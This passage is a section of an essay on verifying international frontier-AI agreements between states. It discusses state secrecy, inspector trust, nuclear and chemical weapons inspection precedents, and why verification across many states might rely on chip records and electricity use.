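### Secrecy between states

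Anthropic had invited METR, both organisations were American, and METR had no frontier model of its own to improve. Neither Chinese inspectors at Anthropic nor American inspectors at DeepSeek would have these advantages. Each host government would assume that some of the inspectors worked for an intelligence service, and that anything they learned about training methods would soon reach developers in their own country.

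Governments can also make secrecy much stricter than companies do. Anthropic could later decide to publish more of METR's evidence. If the same evidence were a state secret, an employee who described it to a foreign inspector might go to prison, so interviews would produce very little. A security agency might also forbid inspectors to disclose that it had removed anything, which would leave readers unable to tell a complete report from a censored one.

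Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Frontier AI is also complex, and the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other much.

Inspectors can sometimes work without seeing everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers and cover displays during some inspections, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. AI inspectors could report only whether a developer had kept a commitment, but other governments would have to trust their judgement, as METR's readers have to trust METR's now.

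Verification gets harder as more states take part. If every state sent inspectors to every other, two states would need two inspection teams, four would need 12 and ten would need 90. A single agency like the IAEA would avoid the duplication, but its staff would come from many member states, and a developer willing to trust one foreign government with its secrets might still refuse to share them with ten.

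IAEA inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds without learning how to build a bomb, but AI inspectors who study a training run closely may learn how to repeat it. An agreement among many states would therefore probably have to rely mostly on chip records and power use, which reveal little about training methods. If a state made its own chips and kept its training runs secret, foreign inspectors might have little evidence except its electricity use.
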